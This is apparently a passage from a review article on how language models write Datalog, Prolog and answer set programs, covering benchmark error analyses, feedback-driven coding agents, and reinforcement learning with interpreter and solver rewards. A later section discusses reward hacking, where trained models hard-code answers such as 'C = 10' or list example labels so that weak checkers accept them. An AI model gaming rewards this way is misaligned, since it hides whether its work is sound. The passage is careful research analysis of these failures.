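The two DeepSeek V4 Flash rows come from the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raises the score by nearly 14 points when the missing declarations are added, but barely changes the score of the programs as written. The reasoning mode produced better rules but left out more declarations.

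Adding the demonstration dataset and its correct output to the prompt raised the average by about six points. Claude Opus 5 had the best direct result this way, 75.7%. A second example made no clear difference on the 40 tasks where the researchers tried it, and neither did English descriptions of the relations. For comparison, the best of three conventional programs that search for rules to fit an example solved 36.0% of the tasks, though these programs are not given the question.

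### Why programs fail to compile

Across all models and prompts, Li and colleagues collected 9,792 direct attempts. Of these, 27.2% did not compile and 14.8% compiled but computed the wrong relation. Another 1% ran out of time or contained no program. The failures to compile had these causes:

| Cause | Share of compile failures |
|---|---|
| Auxiliary predicate without a declaration | 37.0% |
| Rule for an auxiliary predicate with types that Soufflé cannot resolve | 16.7% |
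| Mistakes in Soufflé's own syntax, such as `not` for `!` | 25.8% |
| Wrong types for constants or for the relations in the prompt | 12.8% |
| Ungrounded variables or circular negation | 5.8% |
| Other | 1.9% |

More than half of the failures therefore involve auxiliary predicates. In the supervision program, the most common mistake would be to leave out the line that declares `above`. The three rules would still be right, and they would run in Prolog but not in Soufflé. A model could also declare the columns of `above` as numbers, which would clash with the names in `supervises`.

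The prompt may have encouraged the omission, because it tells the model to output "only final Datalog rules" and doesn't mention declarations. Still, the programs with missing declarations often had other faults too. For 885 programs, the compiler reported no errors except undefined auxiliary predicates. Adding the declarations made 856 of them compile, but only 534 were then correct.

One of Claude Opus 5's programs, meant to list adjacent pairs of words in a text, contained two such errors. Claude invented a relation called `Adjacent`, for two positions with no other position between them, and never declared it. Declaring it would not have fixed the program, because the rule was also ungrounded. It used "no other position" without determining which positions to consider.

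Software can fix some compile errors without involving the model again. In *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) have models write Soufflé programs to find the relevant places in a codebase. Their system first runs each program through Soufflé's parser, which catches errors such as a variable named `count`, a reserved word. If an error has an unambiguous fix, the system applies it. Otherwise it returns the error message to the model.

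### Programs that run but compute the wrong thing

Some errors of meaning are tiny. In one task, GPT 5.6 Sol had to find the Java files that import the Spring framework. Its program matched the reference solution except that it swapped the two arguments of the built-in `contains` test. The program therefore checked whether each import's name occurred inside the word "springframework", rather than the reverse, and returned nothing. Models made the same swap in 37 of the 132 calls that Li and colleagues examined.

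Models also misjudge whether a relation works in both directions. One task gives a list of intersecting roads, in which each pair may appear in only one order, and asks which roads can have a crash. A typical wrong program reported only the first road of each pair, and 62 of 72 attempts at this task failed. Claude Opus 5 made the opposite mistake with a relation named for people of the same generation. It added a rule making the relation symmetric, which the task did not call for, and its program derived about twice as many facts as it should have. Li and colleagues think the models were guessing from the relations' names.

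#### Recursion and auxiliary predicates

Programs fail most often on tasks whose reference solution uses both recursion and an auxiliary predicate, as the supervision program does. With no example in the prompt, the six models solved between 17.7% and 48.9% of these tasks. On tasks that need neither, they solved between 73.9% and 89.1%. The share of programs that don't compile shows a similar pattern:

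| Reference solution uses | Tasks | Programs that did not compile |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46 | 10.4% |
| Recursion only | 31 | 17.4% |
| Auxiliary predicate only | 12 | 29.2% |
| Both | 47 | 49.6% |

An auxiliary predicate mainly adds compile errors, because the model has to declare it, choose its types and use it consistently. Recursion mainly leads to more programs that compile but are wrong. These made up 25.8% of programs on tasks with recursion but no auxiliary predicate, while 17.4% failed to compile.

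Models rarely overlook the need for recursion. Their programs usually contain a recursive rule when the reference solution does, but they get the base case, the recursive step or the variables wrong. Suppose a model wrote this as the recursive rule for `above`:

```
above(X,Z) :- supervises(X,Y), above(X,Z).
```

The faulty rule differs from the correct one by one letter, and it compiles. But it can conclude that X is above Z only if that is already established, so Ana never gets access to Cai's file. In a task with both features, a model can make this kind of mistake inside a relation that it also had to invent and declare.

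Recursive programs also tend to be longer and more complex in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap in correct programs was still about 28 points for recursion and 18 for auxiliary predicates. The figure for auxiliary predicates is harder to interpret because many tasks can be solved without one. For instance, a model could drop `above` and make `may_read` itself recursive. On tasks whose reference solution had an auxiliary predicate, more than a third of the correct programs had none.

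### What feedback fixes

The two coding agents in the study were Codex, running GPT 5.6 Sol, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5. They could use files and a command line but not the web. Each could submit up to four versions of its program. The researchers' software ran each version on the demonstration dataset and returned either the compiler's error message or a sample of the facts the program got wrong. The session ended once the program was exactly right on the demonstration dataset.

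| Average failures per 136 tasks | Did not compile | Compiled but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol, direct | 35.0 | 28.7 |
| Codex with GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 19.7 | 29.0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 0.3 | 17.0 |

Feedback removes almost every compile error because the compiler reports them whatever the data. An error of meaning shows up only if the demonstration happens to expose it. Suppose an agent submitted these two rules:

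```
may_read(X,Y) :- supervises(X,Y).
may_read(X,Z) :- supervises(X,Y), supervises(Y,Z).
```

The program derives exactly the three correct permissions for Ana, Ben and Cai, and the session would end there. But if Cai supervises Dan, the program fails to give Ana access to Dan's file.

In an average run, 129 of Codex's programs and about 132 of Claude Code's were correct on the demonstration, but 17 and 15 of these, respectively, failed on the held-out data. Most of the agents' remaining failures were of this kind, and most were on recursive tasks. Allowing eight versions instead of four raised Codex's score by only 1.5 points and did not raise Claude Code's, because few sessions were still running after the fourth version.

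The example accounts for part of the agents' advantage. Claude Code beat Claude Opus 5 by 22.5 points when the direct prompt contained no example, but by only about 11 points when it did. The study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the agents' other tools.

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, found a similar pattern in answer set programming. In their system, the model sees the solver's output and decides whether to accept it or rewrite the program. They counted the errors that four reasoning models made on large logic-grid puzzles and unusual sudokus:

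| Error in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| Wrong solution | 117 | 127 |
| No solution | 116 | 104 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 9 |

Wrong solutions probably became slightly more common because some programs had both kinds of error, and fixing the syntax let them run. Revision still raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0% across all of the study's test sets and five models. But when a program allows no solution, the model has little information for fixing it, because the solver can't show which constraint is wrong. Models also accepted wrong results. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3, the one model without a reasoning mode.

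### Results in Prolog and answer set programming

DatalogBench covers only one dialect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the current success rate is probably higher. The share of programs that fail to compile is also a poor guide to Prolog, which doesn't require declarations.

Prolog programs can still be wrong very often. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) gave models the text of a law or policy and the facts of a case, and asked for a complete Prolog program that decides the case. They focused on cases they had selected for difficulty. On 35 income tax calculations, OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 44.4% with a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

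Worked examples had a large but unpredictable effect. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on airline baggage fees from 5.7% to 85.8%, but lowered o3's accuracy on tax from 44.4% to 15.2%. Many of the failing programs ran but gave a wrong answer. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was wrongly encoding facts such as a person's filing status. Ordinary programming bugs were rare except in immigration cases.

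*ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 128 answer set programming problems in every run, using feedback from the solver. However, the grader checks only the agent's solution to the puzzle in the prompt, not whether the program would work on another puzzle of the same kind. If Li and colleagues had graded programs only on the demonstration, Codex and Claude Code would have scored about 95% and 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped create Szeider's problems, which may have made them easier for it.

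A proof can show that a program is right on every input, which no number of test datasets can do. In *Case study*, Mesnard, Marianne and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve the first 33 exercises in a well-known Prolog set and prove properties of its programs. A separate program, LPTP, checked the proofs. For a program that finds the last element of a list, Claude proved for lists of any length that the search always ends, that every non-empty list has exactly one last element, and that the program finds the element that comes after all the others.

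The researchers worked with Claude until each exercise was done, which took from 15 minutes to several hours, so the experiment doesn't provide a failure rate. They also almost always gave Claude hints about how to state that a program computes what it should. For the first exercise, for example, they asked how the program related to `append`, a standard relation for joining lists.

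## Can training make a model reason in Prolog?

Training can teach a small model to write Prolog that runs and returns the right answer, but it does not reliably make the model reason in Prolog. In the study that examined this most closely, the most accurate model worked problems out in prose and used Prolog for little more than the final calculation. Models that put more of the reasoning into the program usually scored lower, although one was nearly as accurate.

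Most of this research uses models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Today's largest models write Prolog on request, but small ones often can't, because little public Prolog code exists to train on. Most of the training uses GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. These take a few steps of calculation and rarely need recursion or search, so success on them is weak evidence of how a model would do on the recursive tasks that cause the most trouble in DatalogBench.

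### Learning from example programs

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on questions paired with finished solutions. For a question *x* and a solution made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

so that each token of the solution becomes more likely given the ones before it.

The most widely used training data is GSM8K-Prolog, which Xiaocheng Yang, Bingsen Chen and Yik-Cheung Tam published in 2024. It pairs GSM8K's training problems with Prolog programs. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Poech (2025) ran all 7,473 programs and found 15 whose output differed from the official answer. The official answer was wrong in 14 of those cases.

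One problem says that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. Slightly simplified, its program looks like this:

```
sold(natalia, april, 48).
solve(Total) :-
    sold(natalia, april, A),
    { M = A / 2 },
    { Total = A + M }.
```

The curly braces mark constraints, which are equations that a solver inside Prolog works out. The answer is 72.

Yang and colleagues made extra training data by reordering parts of such programs. The reordered programs are still correct because "A and B" means the same as "B and A". The three conditions of `solve` can appear in six orders, and all six return 72. Supervised training on a single version would penalise the model for writing any of the other five. With several versions in the data, the model can learn that the order doesn't matter.

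Reordering the conditions in some Prolog programs can send the interpreter into an endless search, as the left-recursion example showed. It can also break ordinary Prolog arithmetic, since `M is A / 2` causes an error if `A` has no value yet. The constraints in curly braces avoid the arithmetic problem because the solver can store an equation until the numbers are available.

Later papers cite very different scores for models trained on this data. *From Reasoning to Code* (Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues, 2026) cites 72% on GSM8K for a version of Mistral 7B, while *NeuroProlog* (Zunjare, 2026) lists 47.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The two scores may be for models trained on different versions of the data.

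Zunjare also trained four newer models on GSM8K-Prolog, with and without 200 additional programs that define mathematical concepts such as factorials. Each model could try to repair its programs up to three times:

| Model | Untrained | GSM8K-Prolog | With concept programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 80.3% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.9% | 86.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
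| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.5% | 21.8% | 27.1% |

Training brings small gains, and it made Qwen3-8B worse. Before training, only 7.7% of the model's first attempts ran without an error. Training on GSM8K-Prolog taught it Prolog's syntax and raised this to 69.2%, but did not make it better at solving the problems. Many of the programs that now ran gave wrong answers, and the model became much worse at repairing the ones that failed.

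#### Harder mathematics

Chen and Tam (2025), in *Predicate-Guided Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, built a similar dataset, Prolog-MATH, from 7,500 competition problems. They gave DeepSeek-V3 each problem with a worked solution in prose. The model suggested useful predicates, such as one for solving quadratic equations, and then used them to write a program. The programs gave the right answer for 81.3% of the problems. Chen and Tam then used reinforcement learning on smaller models to find programs for the remaining problems, which raised the total to 97.4%. That figure is the share of the training data they translated with the solutions available, and does not measure how well a model solves new problems.

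On 500 new problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.8% after training on the Prolog programs and 33.2% after training on the original prose solutions. The difference is 18 problems, which could easily be due to chance.

#### Training on proofs rewritten as prose

Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Thought-Like-Pro*, used Prolog only to prepare the training data. Given a question and its correct answer, a model wrote facts, rules and a query. Prolog searched for every proof that reached the answer, and the model rewrote each proof as ordinary prose. Training on that prose taught the model to reason in the same style without a Prolog interpreter.

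In the 2026 journal version, this raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on ProofWriter from 53.7% to 73.9% with one proof per question, and to 98.2% with several. Training on ProofWriter's own reference proofs gave only 64.4%. On GSM8K, the method with several proofs raised accuracy from 79.6% to 87.8%. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.4% to 64.3%. Averaging the trained model's weights with the original weights recovered most of this loss, while accuracy on ProofWriter fell only to 97.3%.

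These results suggest that Prolog proofs make good training data, at least for problems like those in the training set. But the trained model writes prose, so an interpreter still can't check its reasoning. Prolog also doesn't guarantee that the training proofs are right about the original problem. The model that wrote each program already had the answer, so it could have chosen facts that lead to that answer.

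### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example programs, because an interpreter can score the ones that the model writes. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on DeepSeekMath. For each question the model writes a group of *G* answers, and answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage is

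*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Pennino and colleagues give a program 1 point for the right answer, −1 for a wrong answer, −0.5 for a syntax error and −0.1 if it returns nothing within five seconds. Suppose a model writes four programs for the problem about Natalia's clips:

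| What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The program returns 72 | 1.0 | 1.56 |
| It returns 96, because it doesn't halve the sales for May | −1.0 | −1.15 |
| It doesn't load, because a bracket is missing | −0.5 | −0.48 |
| It runs past the time limit | −0.1 | 0.07 |

The mean reward is −0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.74. The correct program becomes much more likely. The program that ran out of time also becomes very slightly more likely, because its reward was above the group's average. If all four programs had returned 72, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

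GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model. It caps the benefit from changing a token's probability in one step, and it usually subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

#### The interpreter as the main teacher

Pennino and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K. They used the dataset's answers to check the interpreter's results, but nobody had to write reference programs in Prolog. The reward combined the points above with smaller ones for putting the reasoning, program and query between the right tags.

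The 3-billion-parameter model improved from about 35% to 78%, but the largest model ran into trouble. The table shows its results after 1,500 training steps:

| Training of the 7B model | No example in prompt | One example in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 81.4% |
| GRPO | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| GRPO with a length reward | 78.0% | 85.6% |
| GRPO with a length reward and no KL penalty | 88.2% | 89.3% |

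These scores count a problem as solved if any of four programs gives the right answer. A user who didn't already know the answer would still have to pick the right program, so the scores are not comparable with those for a single attempt.

With ordinary GRPO, the model's responses shrank to about 41 tokens, and when the prompt contained an example, it scored well below the untrained model's 81.4%. Pennino and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which they say held the model too close to its starting point. That is hard to reconcile with the drop, since a model held close to its starting point should score about as well as it did before training. Adding a reward for reasoning of roughly 90 to 130 tokens also reversed the decline while the KL penalty was still in place. Removing the penalty then improved results further, especially without an example in the prompt.

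The improvement also held on a version of GSM8K with two extra clauses in each question. When the prompt contained an example, ordinary GRPO lowered the model's score from 58.8% to 20.1%, while GRPO with the length reward and no KL penalty raised it to 71.7%.

Some programs stated an answer without any reasoning. *The Interpreter as Teacher* (2026), a shorter version of the study, shows one that consists of the fact `shoe_budget(104)` and a query asking for the shoe budget. If 104 is the right answer, this program earns as many points for correctness as one that calculates it. Pennino and colleagues say that smaller models often wrote such programs, but they don't report how often.

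### Four prompts and three rewards

Mellgren and colleagues measured how much of the working appears in the program. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on 1,750 GSM8K problems and tested it on 375 others. They compared four prompts, all of which ask for step-by-step reasoning in prose before the program:

- **Base** gives a short template in which the program is a single rule that sets `X` to the final answer.
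- **Struct** asks for numbered reasoning steps and tells the model to define constants or intermediate values if necessary.
- **Declare** requires a named fact for every number in the problem, such as `days(5)`. The `solve` rule must look these facts up and may not contain the numbers themselves.
- **Reflect** is similar to Struct but tells the model to review its prose reasoning and correct it before writing the program.

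The experiments combined each prompt with three sets of rewards. Suite 1 gives 2 points for the right answer, 1 for a wrong answer that is a number and 0.5 for other programs that execute. It adds points for using the required tags and for basic features of Prolog, such as a `solve` rule. Suite 2 also rewards similarity to the reference program in predicate names and in overall meaning, which a small language model measures.

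Suite 3 adds a reward for structure. A program gains 0.25 for each predicate other than `solve`, up to three, and 0.30 for each constraint in curly braces, also up to three. If `solve` just assigns a number to the answer, the structure reward falls to a fifth of its value. During training, the weight on correctness rises from 15% to 45% and the weight on structure from 15% to 25%.

Mellgren and colleagues also ran the trained models in four ways. In the single-try mode, the model writes one program, and its output is taken as the answer. In the multiple-try mode, the model writes up to 20 programs, and the first number that any of them returns is taken as the answer, right or wrong. In the two agentic modes, the model calls the interpreter itself and sees the result. One agentic mode has the model keep revising within a single conversation, while the other has it start afresh when it gets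 stuck.

#### Reinforcement learning against imitation

With the Struct prompt and suite 1, reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning in every mode:

| Way of running | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | 21.6% | 85.3% |
| Multiple tries | 65.1% | 89.9% |
| Agentic, one conversation | 79.2% | 84.3% |
| Agentic, fresh starts | 55.5% | 86.1% |

The best scores are 89.87% for reinforcement learning and 79.2% for supervised training. The comparison probably understates what supervised training can do, because supervised training used the same settings as reinforcement learning, including a single pass through the 1,750 examples. Zunjare trained for three passes on several times as many examples.

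Accuracy was lower on GSM8K's official test, where the best score was 80.21%, from a model trained on all 7,473 problems and given multiple tries. Mellgren and colleagues point to the official test's more varied wording. Another possible reason is that their own 375 problems came from GSM8K's public training set, which the base model may already have been trained on. They give no score for the same model before training, in Prolog or in prose, so the results don't show whether learning Prolog made it better at arithmetic problems.

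They also report that the model came close to some models with 7 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and suggest that using Prolog can partly make up for small size. But the prompt for those questions asked only for a program that sets `X` to the number of the chosen option, so Prolog did none of the reasoning. The researchers partly acknowledge this, saying that the test mainly measures whether the model can write well-formed Prolog for an option number.

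### The trade-off between accuracy and auditability

An auditable program is one in which a reader can follow how the answer comes about. To measure this, Mellgren and colleagues call a program structurally valid if it has at least one predicate besides `solve` and at least one constraint in curly braces. The table shows accuracy and, after the slash, structural validity with multiple tries:

| Prompt | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 |
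|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.3% / 0.3% | 84.5% / 0.3% | 82.9% / 0.0% |
| Struct | 89.9% / 1.6% | 84.5% / 3.2% | 83.7% / 89.6% |
| Declare | 66.9% / 94.7% | 73.6% / 92.5% | 62.4% / 90.4% |
| Reflect | 88.5% / 1.3% | 88.3% / 0.3% | 87.7% / 91.5% |

The most accurate combination, Struct with suite 1, produced structurally valid programs for only six of the 375 problems. When asked how many cakes Louise still needed to bake, for example, the model solved the problem in seven numbered sentences and then wrote `solve(C) :- C = 10.` The three Declare models wrote valid programs at least 90% of the time, but their accuracy was between 62% and 74%. Mellgren and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between accuracy and auditability.

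Reflect with suite 3 is a strong counterexample in the paper's own results, with 87.73% accuracy and 91.47% structural validity. It solved three fewer problems than Reflect with suite 1 but wrote 338 more structurally valid programs. The best model overall solved only eight more problems than Reflect with suite 3. With 375 problems, scores near 88% have a margin of error of about three points either way, so neither gap in problems solved is clear evidence that structure lowers accuracy.

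#### How general is it?

The accuracy lost by rewarding structure depends heavily on the prompt. The fairest comparison keeps the prompt the same and changes only the reward. With the Struct prompt, moving from reward suite 1 to suite 3 lowered accuracy by 6 points with multiple tries and by 21 with a single try. With the Reflect prompt, the losses were less than 1 point and 2.4 points. Suite 3 also changes several things besides structure, including the weight on correctness, so these losses may have other causes.

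Declare's low scores seem to come from its prompt, which requires the model to name every number, look each one up and combine them correctly. Mellgren and colleagues found that the Declare programs often failed because a variable never received a value. The structure reward did not cause the low scores, because Declare's programs were at least as structured under suite 1. Mellgren and colleagues also state that suite 3 raised Declare's structural validity from 49.60% to 94.67%, but in their results both figures belong to suite 1, the first from a single try and the second from multiple tries.

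The detailed error analysis compares the most accurate Struct model with two Declare models. Struct and Declare are the prompts that differ most. The analysis leaves out Reflect with suite 3, the model that best combines accuracy with structure.

Prolog-MATH offers some evidence that rewarding structure can help. Chen and Tam gave a program with a wrong answer a quarter of the full reward if it correctly used the suggested predicates. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way found programs for an additional 9.7% of the training problems, compared with 7.8% when only right answers were rewarded. The models could see the worked solutions, so the task was easier than solving a new problem.

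The trade-off therefore seems to come more from particular prompts and rewards than from writing auditable programs in general. However, the Reflect result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because Mellgren and colleagues report only one training run for each combination, using one small model and one kind of problem.

### Is this reward hacking?

Mellgren and colleagues interpret the short programs as reward hacking, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes as a model earning more of the reward it trains on while doing worse at the real goal. Here the real goal was to reason in Prolog and get the right answer, but suite 1 mostly rewards the right answer.

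The comparison between rewards supports part of this interpretation. With the prompt unchanged, adding the other rewards raised structural validity from 1.6% to 89.6% for Struct and from 1.3% to 91.5% for Reflect. GRPO also helps explain why training under suite 1 favors short programs. A structured program that returns 10 gets no more reward for correctness than `C = 10`, but it has more places for an error. If the model's prose is usually right, programs that copy the answer from it will get more reward on average.

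*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar problem in tasks where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often list the label of each example instead, and the checker accepts the list because it tests only those examples. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a checker that looked only at outcomes picked the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

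But the evidence that Mellgren's models learned on their own to get around the task is weaker. All four prompts included instructions to solve the problem in prose first, and the Base prompt's template included an instruction to then put the final number into the program. In the agentic modes, the message after a failed program contained the same kind of template. A model that writes `C = 10` under these instructions may just be following them.

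Without a baseline for how structured the programs were before training, we can't tell whether suite 1 made the model's Prolog less structured or left an existing habit unchanged. The results do show that suite 1 fails to encourage structure. Showing reward hacking in the stricter sense would require tracking structure during training and finding that it fell as the reward rose.

### What the structure score can detect

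The structure score reliably detects programs like `solve(C) :- C = 10.`, which has neither a second predicate nor a constraint. But it doesn't test whether the program calculates anything. This program for Natalia's clips counts as valid:

```
total(72).
solve(X) :- total(T), { X = T }.
```

It has one extra predicate and one constraint. It would probably also avoid suite 3's penalty for hard-coding, because `solve` doesn't contain the number itself. Mellgren and colleagues don't report how many of their valid programs were like this.

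The score also rejects some programs that do calculate the answer. For a problem about 36 pets, of which a quarter are dogs and half are cats, one of the paper's models wrote a rule that subtracts 25% and 50% of 36 from 36. Prolog did the arithmetic and returned 9, but the program had no second predicate, so it would count as invalid. So the 1.6% figure doesn't mean that the other 98.4% of programs merely stated an answer.

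A structured program can also misrepresent the problem. Mellgren and colleagues print a Declare program that uses the fact `working_days(Walter, 5).` to represent that Walter works five days a week. The capital letter makes `Walter` a variable, so the fact means that everyone works five days a week. The program still works because the problem mentions only one worker. With a second worker on different hours, it could have given one person's hours to the other.

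A better test would be to change the numbers in a program and run it again. If April's sales were 60 clips instead of 48, the original program for Natalia would return 90. The version with `total(72)` has no April figure to change and would return 72 however many clips she sold.

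## Can a model write its reasoning as steps that a solver checks one by one?

A model can do this if someone has already put the problem's premises into logic. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write such steps, and 96.6% of them passed the solver's check. Success is much rarer when a system also has to translate everything from English. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the translator, and fewer than half of the solutions passed, even on simple generated problems.

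The idea was first applied to reasoning written in prose. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Natural Program, a format in which the model numbers every premise and step and notes which ones each step uses. GPT-3.5 then checked each step, seeing only that step and what it cited. On a test in which half of the solutions were faulty, it judged 69% of the solutions correctly, compared with 52% when it read whole solutions at once. It still missed cases where the solution misread the question. In one problem about a girl's coins, the solution converted her quarters into pennies, although the question asked only how many penny coins she had.

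A solver doesn't make GPT-3.5's errors of judgement, but the model has to write its steps in logic.

### What the solver checks

The question of whether Ana may read Cai's file has five premises:

```
h1: supervises(ana,ben)
h2: supervises(ben,cai)
h3: ∀x∀y (supervises(x,y) → above(x,y))
h4: ∀x∀y∀z ((supervises(x,y) ∧ above(y,z)) → above(x,z))
h5: ∀x∀y (above(x,y) → may_read(x,y))
```

Suppose the model has already concluded in step s1 that Ben is above Cai. Its next step might look like this:

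```
{
  "id": "s2",
  "dependencies": ["h1", "h4", "s1"],
  "conclusion": "above(ana,cai)",
  "rule": "IMPLICATION_ELIMINATION"
}
```

The four fields are an identifier, the dependencies, a conclusion and a rule, as in the earlier table of steps. The rule here is a general form of inference, "from *if A then B* and *A*, conclude *B*". The fields are written in JSON, a common notation for structured data that even small models write fairly reliably.

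To check the step, a program gives the solver everything the step cites, together with the opposite of its conclusion:

supervises(ana,ben) ∧ above(ben,cai) ∧ h4 ∧ ¬above(ana,cai)

The solver looks for an assignment, meaning a choice of who supervises whom and who is above whom, that makes all of this true at once. None exists here, because Ana supervises Ben and Ben is above Cai, so by h4 Ana must be above Cai, which contradicts the last part. The solver reports "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, so the step is valid.

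Now suppose the model forgets to cite s1:

supervises(ana,ben) ∧ h4 ∧ ¬above(ana,cai)

This time an assignment exists, one in which Ana supervises Ben and nobody is above anybody. Rule h4 holds because its condition is never met, and Ana is not above Cai. The solver returns "sat" and can provide this assignment as a counterexample, which shows that the step is invalid even though its conclusion is true.

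The test has some gaps. If the cited premises contradict each other, no assignment satisfies them, so any conclusion passes. A step that only repeats a premise also passes. The test doesn't cover the rule name, which needs a separate check.

Solvers are dependable on questions this small. Zhang and colleagues attempted 31,588 such checks on steps from three versions of one model. Z3 and another solver, cvc5, gave the same verdict on all 30,934 steps that reached them, and the proof assistant Isabelle confirmed all 18,734 steps that Z3 accepted. The other 654 never reached a solver, mostly because the model had written a formula that the software couldn't read.

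### Rewarding a fully checked solution

Chen and colleagues built their training method, PRoSFI, around this format after asking for Lean proofs didn't work. They had prompted two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters to follow each piece of prose reasoning with a Lean proof. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did often consisted only of `simp`, a general-purpose command that tells Lean to simplify the statement, so they had little connection to the prose.

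Training didn't fix this. A model trained to write Lean earned the full reward on only 13.8% of hard problems and 4.4% of even harder ones. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes shows it, and a model this small rarely wrote a useful proof. PRoSFI is much less demanding, because the model only has to state each step and what it follows from, and the solver works out the proof.

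Under the reward scale described earlier, a right answer gets 1.0 if every step passes but only 0.3 if any step fails. If the model correctly answered that Ana may read Cai's file but didn't cite s1, it would get 0.3 instead of 1.0.

Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a dataset of generated logic puzzles set in short stories. For comparison, they also used GRPO to train another copy with a reward for only the answer and basic formatting. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged whether the reasoning was sound, meaning that the answer was right and every step leading to it was valid.

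| Test problems | Measure | Answer-only reward | PRoSFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard | Right answers | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| | Sound reasoning | 22.0% | 76.1% |
| ProverQA, extra hard | Right answers | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| | Sound reasoning | 11.9% | 56.1% |
| Knights and Knaves, eight people | Right answers | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| | Sound reasoning | 47.9% | 80.9% |

In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the task is to work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. The researchers trained separate models on these puzzles, with three to seven people in each.

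When only the answer was rewarded, the model learned to answer correctly, but its reasoning was still usually unsound. Before training, it got 46.0% of the hard ProverQA problems right, about what guessing would give, since the researchers had removed every problem whose answer was "uncertain". Training doubled its accuracy, but soundness rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. In one solution, the model inferred "selfless" from "not self-centered", which the premises did not support. In another, it concluded that a man had overcome a challenge because he was motivated, which is plausible but doesn't follow.

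The gain in soundness is large, but the reward may not explain all of it. Unlike the answer-only prompt, PRoSFI's prompt also includes an instruction to write small, explicit steps. The printed answer-only prompt contains only English, although the paper describes it as including formal premises. The judge is a language model, and the researchers checked only ten of its verdicts for each method. They found it accurate, though slightly too strict with PRoSFI.

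The results for the Lean version are inconsistent. According to the text, accuracy and soundness were lower than with the answer-only reward, but the reported scores on the hard problems are higher, at 92.3% and 33.1%.

A solution can pass every check and still be unsound by this definition, because the formal steps may leave out part of the prose. But Chen and colleagues found that a full reward predicted soundness much better than a right answer did. They also used the check after training, sampling several solutions and picking one that passed, which raised soundness further.

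### Deciding which steps count

PRoSFI gives one reward to the whole response, so a single bad step lowers the score of all the good ones. PROOF-R1, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, scores each step separately:

| Result of the checks | Score |
|---|---|
| The step is malformed | 0 |
| The conclusion doesn't follow from trusted dependencies | 0.1 |
| It follows, but the named rule is wrong or the step adds nothing new | 0.3 |
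| The step passes every check | 1.0 |

The checker accepts a statement that a step cites only if it is an original premise or an earlier conclusion that passed. In one test problem, the premises said that Jayceon has no raw talent, and that he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. He must therefore be dedicated. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B concluded that he isn't. The checker rejected this step, and then the next one for citing it.

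PROOF-R1 also traces which steps the answer depends on by following the listed dependencies backwards from the final answer to the premises. Zhang and colleagues call the result the answer-supporting dependency closure. Suppose the model uses steps s1, s2 and s3 to prove that Ana may read Cai's file, and also concludes that Ben may read it. The conclusion about Ben is valid, but the answer doesn't depend on it, so it lies outside the closure.

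The training signal for each step combines both ideas. Leaving out some technical adjustments, it is

3 × (*score* − *usual score for that rule*) + *answer credit*

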